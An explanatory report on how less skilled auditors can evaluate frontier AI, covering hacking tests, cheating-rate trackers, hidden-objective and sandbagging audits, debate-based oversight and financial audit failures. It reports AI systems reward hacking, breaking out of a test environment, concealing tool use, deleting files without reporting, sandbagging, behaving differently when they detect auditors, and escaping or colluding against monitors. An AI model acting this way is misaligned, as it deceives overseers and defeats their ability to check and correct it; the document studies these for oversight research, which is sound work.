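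These rules assume that a suitable expert exists. The gemmologist knows at least as much about diamonds as the jeweller, so hiring one closes the gap in expertise. A radiologist who reads scans less well than the scan company's system would only narrow it. The radiologist could still help design a trial, but when the radiologist and the system disagree about a scan and there is no biopsy, the radiologist's opinion can't settle which is right.

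### The chess engine and the adviser

A chess engine is the best example of a system that a less skilled examiner can judge. Suppose a company claims that its engine is stronger than the world champion. An auditor who barely knows how the pieces move could arrange a match and count the wins, without understanding any of the moves. Winning 65 or more out of 100 games (ignoring draws) would support the claim, because an engine only as strong as the champion would do that less than once in 500 matches.

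Auditors don't have to match the skill of the systems they examine when outcomes soon show how well those systems perform. A beginner can certify the best chess player in the world from its game results, and a wider skill gap makes this easier because a much stronger engine needs fewer games to establish that it is better. The same is true of weather forecasts and of scan readings that are later checked by biopsy.

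The strongest counterexample is advice whose results come late or never. Suppose the hospital's AI system recommends offering lung scans to smokers from the age of 45 instead of 50. It could take 15 years to learn whether this saved lives, and the system would be long obsolete by then. Without a control group, the hospital would also never know what would have happened if it had ignored the advice. If the hospital makes a decision only once, such as whether to merge with a neighbour, an examiner may never be able to score the advice.

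A defender of track records could reply that people already have good reason to trust an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, because the same methods have correctly predicted many earlier eclipses. Similarly, an AI system that had correctly forecast many shorter-term results might deserve some trust about longer-term ones.

This is a fair reply if the system uses the same methods for short-term and long-term forecasts and tries equally hard at both. We can safely assume this of astronomers, but less safely of an AI system trained with rewards, because its trainers could reward accuracy only where somebody could check the answer. Elsewhere, they may have rewarded answers that sounded right to a human grader. Such a system could make excellent one-year forecasts while its fifteen-year forecasts were mainly persuasive.

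An auditor could honestly certify that the hospital system's one-year forecasts had been accurate, but should leave the question of whether to start scanning at 45 out of the certificate.

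## How much can outside tests establish about the strongest models?

Outside examiners can tell that an AI has broken into a computer network even if they couldn't do it themselves, so some of their firmest results are about AI hacking. They have a harder time judging a model's conduct, such as whether it cheats or hides what it is trying to do.

### Every completed run broke in

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest hacking test so far. The institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models. Its Zero Energy test simulates the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

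Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model's only instruction was to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password. An examiner can score a run just by comparing two strings of characters. But understanding how the models got in took expertise, because they had designed their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

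OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results support a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, but they don't show how much harder a task it could complete. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

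AISI had spent five months building the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. The two successful models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Other tests leave more room for higher scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests the security firm ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. An examiner can still measure progress on a test like that, at least until a model solves nearly all of it.

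AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9 reports that this amounted to assuming an attacker already had a foothold. The scoring was still correct, but the test was slightly easier than AISI intended. The next version will separately test attacks that start with and without a foothold.

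The conditions favoured the models in other ways too. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. An examiner could therefore certify that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network under these conditions. The result doesn't establish that a customer could get the released version to do this, or that the model would go undetected at a real company.

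AISI says the results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the top of OpenAI's scale. An outside test can confirm such a claim fairly easily, since a few successes are enough. If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was incapable of such an attack, that model's failures would have been much weaker support. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

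### How often agents cheat

A capable agent may also get a good score without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an earlier AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei seems to have begun this way. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and looked for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

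In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
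| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to give a buyer choosing between the first and last models in the table for unsupervised work a good reason to prefer the first. The companies didn't write the test, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. But this means outsiders can't judge the questions and have to trust Gray Swan about them.

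GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is an average of its cheating rates in 25 scenarios, not the chance that it will cheat on the next task. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A model with a score of 4.1% might cheat every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than other companies would.

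Repeating a scenario gives a better estimate of how a model behaves in it but doesn't test the model in new situations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, it could still, by the rule of three, be prone to cheating in about 12% of situations like these. Even that figure assumes that the 25 are a random sample, which they aren't, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

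The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting the deletion. Some people would call that careless rather than cheating.

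A small experiment shows how much a task's wording can matter. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and left a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games. Five games are too few to show that it had stopped using the engine altogether, but the wording clearly made a difference. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. That seems fair, though it doesn't explain why Astra didn't mention the engine.

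Testers also need to detect cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that they usually rely on people or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can record whenever a model uses one. This lets a less skilled examiner get a reliable count, but the count covers only the planted loopholes, and a clever model may find one that the tester never thought of.

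Teams of agents are a further problem for anyone who relies on a rate like Gray Swan's, because a low rate for one agent may not apply to a large team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

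Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, raises the concern that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this in an Anthropic study from August, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a bad sign, but a low rate offers less reassurance, because a model might behave well on ordinary tasks and badly on the rare ones where it could gain much more, or it might behave well because it has noticed the test.

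### Models that notice who is asking

In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers gave a model the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the person asking. Any systematic difference in the answers was therefore likely caused by that change.

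When the person appeared to work at an AI lab, the model tended to give more cautious answers, and its reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, which is mildly reassuring, but the average can be small even if behavior changes a lot in a few tasks. If a model switched from a dangerous answer to a safe one in 1 task out of 100 and otherwise behaved the same, the average would move by only one percentage point, even though that task might matter more to an auditor than the other 99.

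Auditors are a recognisable kind of user. They ask about sabotage and weapons, and many of them used to work at AI labs. If a model is more careful with users like this, auditors' tests will make it look slightly safer than it is for everyone else.

Older models sometimes wrote, in their reasoning before an answer, that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models this is "no longer visible". A newer model may adjust its answer without writing down why, so someone who reads the transcript sees only a cautious answer and can't tell whether the next customer would have received the same one.

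That makes the examiner's job much bigger. One revealing sentence in a transcript can be enough to alert the examiner, but without such sentences the examiner has to compare large groups of answers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time to lab employees and 7% of the time to other people. The examiner needs about 2,200 runs with each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The examiner doesn't need to be cleverer than the model, but does need to guess which identities matter and recognise an unsafe answer. Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

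### Looking for a planted fault

Researchers have tested auditors by deliberately giving a model a hidden fault and seeing which auditors find it. These exercises are the closest thing available to a measured detection rate for hidden aims.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from a *reward model*, the separate AI that grades answers during training, even where this made its answers worse for the user. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models had certain biases, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, so it would add chocolate to dishes where chocolate didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

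Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the training data and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed.

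Access plausibly made the difference, because the training data contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting, but the numbers alone are weak evidence for this. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The other three teams all succeeded, but that is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The teams also knew they were in an auditing game, so they had more reason to keep looking than an auditor who expects a clean report.

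Later exercises have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at AISI tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team couldn't reliably tell which. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, but looking inside the models was more promising.

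Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better at revealing their full ability, and did so consistently. An auditor could use this method to find out how capable a model is, if the company allows outsiders to train it. But some honest models also improved, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, increased the number of test cases to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator here was an AI agent, and it did best with tools that generated many varied questions for the model. Tools for looking inside the model helped less, so deep access isn't always the most useful kind, at least for that investigator. Behaviours taught through invented documents were also much easier to find than those taught through examples of the behaviour. Marks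 and colleagues had used invented documents, so their three successful teams may have had a relatively easy case.

People had thought of all these faults and knew how to plant them. A fault that arose on its own in training might leave no telltale documents to search for, and a model more capable than its auditors might hide it better. The measured detection rates probably overstate how often auditors would catch the faults that worry people most.

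### Documents, people and time

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products, and that companies granting more access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, and regard the first as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Embedded evaluators should move audits towards the second level, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word.

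Maurice Chiodo thinks this kind of plan overlooks what auditors most need. Chiodo is a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." An engineer can say in five minutes which document matters and which test the whole team privately distrusts.

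The successful teams in Anthropic's exercise worked from data and weights, and a search tool can get through a great many files. But those teams had one model and one planted fault to investigate. An outsider examining a whole company may not know that a file exists, or that a meeting changed the plan it describes, unless someone tells them.

Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors need a counterpart for everyone who helped build the model, because they can't audit a kind of work that none of them does. On this view, a team with nobody who has designed reinforcement-learning tasks couldn't judge whether a company's tasks encourage cheating. Current teams would find this standard hard to meet. Apollo and METR have each placed about six people in a company, while a frontier model needs specialists in data, training, security, hardware and much else.

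Requiring auditors to match a developer's expertise seems too strict as a general rule. AISI didn't need the expertise of OpenAI's training team to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, because the outcome was easy to recognise. The requirement is much more convincing for claims about how a company made its model or why a safeguard should work, because an auditor without the relevant background could miss errors in the company's explanation.

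Because models may recognise tests, Chiodo wants auditors to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". But Steinhardt isn't convinced by having people evaluate random interactions, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Real conversations lack the artificial feel of a test, so they are a better guide to how a model behaves with ordinary users, but they are a poor way to find rare faults. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a serious fault, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any, and the reader still has to recognise it. There are also no customer conversations to sample before release, which is when AISI ran its attacks on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor would sensibly use tests to look for dangers before release and later sample real conversations to check how well the tests predicted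 the model's behaviour.

What auditors may publish is also in dispute. Amodei says Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. A full account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals do the same, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, has the more practical worry that redactions will be a political and commercial question. The word "proprietary" could cover a great deal that a company would prefer to keep unpublished.

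Products that other companies build with these models need their own audits. Davis and colleagues compare such audits with aerospace certification, which requires independent outside auditors and a traceable process that follows a standard.

The AI audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed depart from that model, including in who carries them out. They note that work called an AI audit often lacks independent oversight. Only 29.3% of the 58 documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Davis and colleagues searched for documents in November 2024, so their review doesn't cover the embedded teams of 2026. In any case, those teams examine the developers' models and safeguards rather than other companies' products.

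## Can auditors borrow the missing skill from other AI systems?

An accountant who can't value diamonds hires a gemmologist. There may be no human expert who can assess the strongest AI systems, but another AI system might be able to. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the task in hand. An encouraging early result came from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people who consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions did much better than the chatbot alone or than they did without it.

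An auditor can borrow skill from other AI systems in three main ways. One AI can search another for faults. An AI can criticise a piece of work while a person decides whether the criticism is right. Two AIs can argue opposite sides in front of a less skilled judge. In each case someone less skilled has to decide what to believe, and the methods differ mainly in how easy they make that decision.

### An AI that searches for faults

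Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of a tester's work. The user writes an instruction describing a situation, such as a manager asking an agent to hide a safety problem. An "auditor" model acts out the situation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. In Petri's first run, Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models and found deception, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. AISI has since made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

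For the scan company, an auditing AI could write ten thousand referral letters with hidden instructions in the time a human tester needs for fifty. If one works, the tester can resend it and watch what the agent does. This check takes little skill, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the tool.

When an auditing tool finds nothing, the value of that result depends on the tool's detection rate and on whether the model noticed the test. Anthropic gave the third version of Petri an add-on to make its tests harder to recognise, by running them with the instructions and software that the model would have in real use. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well auditors identified planted faults. People with AI assistance scored 21.9% and the best AI model scored 37.1%, though the difference could be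 due to chance.

### When other models supply the answer key

A search tool also needs a way to tell when an answer is wrong. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes AuditDM, a tool for testing models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers trained an AI to write questions and alter pictures so that the model under test would answer differently from a group of other models. In 20,000 attempts on a small Google model, 91.1% exposed an error, compared with 21.4% for the same system without the training. The researchers used two stronger models to judge what counted as an error, and people settled the cases where those two disagreed.

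During its training, however, AuditDM treats the group's agreed answer as correct. This assumes that the audited model is rarely right when all the others are wrong. The researchers say they tested this assumption and it held. That is plausible when a small model is compared with others that are as good or better, but the assumption fails when the audited model is the best in the group.

Suppose an auditor compares the scan company's system with three rival systems on 1,000 scans. The rivals agree with each other on 950 of them, and the company's system disagrees with all three on 30 of those, which the auditor lists as faults. If biopsies later show that the company's system was right about 20 of the 30, two-thirds of the listed faults are scans that it read correctly and all three rivals misread. Retraining the system to match the rivals on those 20 scans would make it worse. And if all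 four systems misread another 15 scans in the same way, none of those would be on the list.

The disagreements are still useful because they let the auditor follow up 30 patients instead of 1,000. But the auditor needs that follow-up to find out which answers were right, and it won't uncover the 15 shared mistakes.

AI models often seem to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. If three judges were each right 88% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. The panels gained almost nothing because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Three AI auditors that agree may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

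### An AI that criticises, and a person who decides

OpenAI tested the second approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. An AI critic found substantially more of these bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

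One of the examples shows why this can work. A program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked that the file's location started with those letters. The critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reviewer who would not have found this flaw can still confirm it by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and testing whether the program opens a file from it.

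Many criticisms are harder to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist responded to several criticisms with the comment "not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable". An auditor could easily accept a criticism on the same basis, and would then be trusting the AI critic without checking its claim.

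People also miss many of an AI's mistakes even when they are looking for them. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that subject experts who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. An auditor without their knowledge of the subject would probably do worse.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. The judges in those pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism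 without checking it.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, so an auditor should test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

### The idea behind debate

A criticism can also be wrong, so somebody may need to criticise it in turn. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The proposal depends on their claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

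Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea called an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover it doesn't trust. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a second prover can help.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge doesn't have time to count them, so Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, say 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most ten rounds they reach a single number, and Alice is claiming, for example, that 871 is prime. The judge can disprove that by dividing 871 by 13, which gives 67. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds. If Alice's count had been right,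 Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

If the debaters were perfect, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

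The judge may also need to read very little. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that is wrong. Each result is a 0 or a 1. If there are *s* steps, Bob needs log₂ *s* binary digits to say which one he means. The judge reads those and three more, namely the result of that step and its two inputs:

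digits read = log₂ *s* + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 digits.

An auditor's questions rarely break down so neatly. Nobody knows how to reduce "the system will behave the same in a hospital as it did in our tests" to a single sum. Bob must also be able to find the mistake, and the judge must be able to see the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, even brilliant debaters can't help an auditor establish whether a company ran its tests if the company withholds the records.

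*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a person questioning a single AI. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 10% and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass three checks at most one time in a thousand, however persuasive the AI is.

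### What happens when people judge debates

The best-known positive result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. AIs debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges had to choose between two answers:

| Help given to the judge | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% right | 48% right |
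| One AI adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate between two AIs | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story and the judges had not, and software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The judges were therefore more like auditors who lack access than auditors who lack skill.

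*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

The newest large experiment with people is more encouraging about skill, though the scores are low. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time,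 and no auditor could sign an opinion based on 57.6% accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. But training an AI to win debates would reward it for using whatever tricks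 work.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a word limit, the criticisms grew longer until the critic won almost every time. When criticisms were limited to at most 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic.

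Debate depends on people resisting falsehoods better than they resist truths, and there is some evidence that they do. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that the truth had a smaller advantage when an AI was arguing than when a person was, and suggests that the advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest AI judge but made them about 3% worse for stronger ones. An auditor would therefore need a rough estimate of the skill gap before choosing a method.

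### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured that gap with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They called the overseer the Guard and the AI trying to get past it Houdini. If their ratings in a game are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

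Each model got separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in four games. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating, which comes from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. General ability can help one role more than the other. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. In a game about hidden flaws in code, general ability helped Houdini more than Guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

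The researchers then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other players find the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

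A judge who guesses will be right half the time in a debate, so debate's large lead over the other methods is misleading. The chances of successful oversight fall further as the capability gap between auditor and system widens.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Short steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). In games that strongly favour Houdini, a single step works best.

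The games are much simpler than an audit, and the models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be. A 400-point gap is also large, since people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. An auditing model a few months behind its target probably faces a smaller gap, though a person may face a larger one.

### Who checks the auditing AI?

An auditor who relies on a second AI to certify the first has to explain why anyone should trust the second. A third AI could examine the second, and a fourth the third, but eventually a person has to be able to check something.

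If the auditing AI reports a fault, the auditor often doesn't have to trust the report, because they can reproduce the fault. If it reports none, the auditor needs to know how often it misses faults, which they can measure by testing it on systems with known faults. But the AI investigator's success in *AuditBench* varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the faults, so a good record on one kind of fault may not carry over to another. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive a judge instead of arguing honestly. This would be especially worrying if the AIs were copies of the same model.

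The auditing AI may also belong to the auditee. Anthropic built Petri, and a firm that used it to audit Claude would have relied on the auditee's tool. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. That was a good move, but Petri still needs a model to act as the auditor, and many of the best models belong to companies that need auditing. Such a company could change the model between two audits or withdraw it.

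Accounting firms are in a similar position. EY is putting AI agents into 160,000 audits, using a system built on Microsoft's technology (EY, 2026). If Microsoft asked EY for assurance on its AI, EY's staff might be using Microsoft's own tools to examine it.

Auditors can get independent help from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An auditor can keep one version on its own computers, where the auditee can't change it or see the questions. The best open-weight models seem to be only months behind the best publicly available closed models, and for many audits that lag seems acceptable in exchange for independence. The lag will be longer if the auditee has a stronger unreleased model, and an open-weight model may still share the audited model's blind spots.

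In October 2026 the AICPA published guidance for auditors of financial statements who use AI tools (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Under the guidance, the partner in charge should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. The auditor remains responsible for supervision, review and the final opinion. According to CalCPA, the Californian accountants' society, rules written before auditors had these tools still largely govern their use.

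The AICPA's position is sensible, and it rules out blaming the software for a wrong opinion. When an AI tool finds a fault in a ledger, a partner can take responsibility for that finding because someone at the firm can check the entry. To take responsibility for a tool's clean report on a frontier model, the partner would need good evidence of how often the tool misses faults in such models.

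## What do failures of financial audits show?

Courts and regulators have investigated some of the worst financial audit failures, and their findings help to show how much an auditor's skill matters. An audit can fail because the auditor lacked independence, gathered too little evidence or did not understand the subject, and large failures usually involve more than one of these. Among four of the best-known cases, lack of skill was a leading cause in only one.

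### Enron: an auditor that also gave the advice

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts and to report profits on deals that were partly with itself. The rules then let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts only if outsiders had put up, and could lose, at least 3% of the partnership's capital. In one partnership, Chewco, cash from another Enron partnership backed part of the outsiders' stake, so they had less than 3% at risk.

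Arthur Andersen audited Enron and gave it clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in February 2002 that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of partnerships, arrangements it was also checking as Enron's auditor. The committee found that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities as auditor.

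Another expert at Andersen would probably have made little difference to its audits of Enron, because the firm already employed people who saw problems. Carl Bass, one of its technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001. A month earlier, Andersen's partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and mentioned in their notes that fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen did say that Enron had withheld important facts about Chewco, and a more skilled auditor might have asked more questions about it.

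Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997 shortly before it collapsed. In 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. By then Congress had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

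### Wirecard: cash that no bank had confirmed

Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean opinions from EY for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). Wirecard said it kept large sums in Asian bank accounts run by a trustee.

Auditors usually check a bank balance by writing to the bank. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank about an account where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. In June 2020, two Philippine banks that supposedly now held the money said the documents about it were false. EY refused to sign the latest accounts. Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency, owing creditors almost $4 billion.

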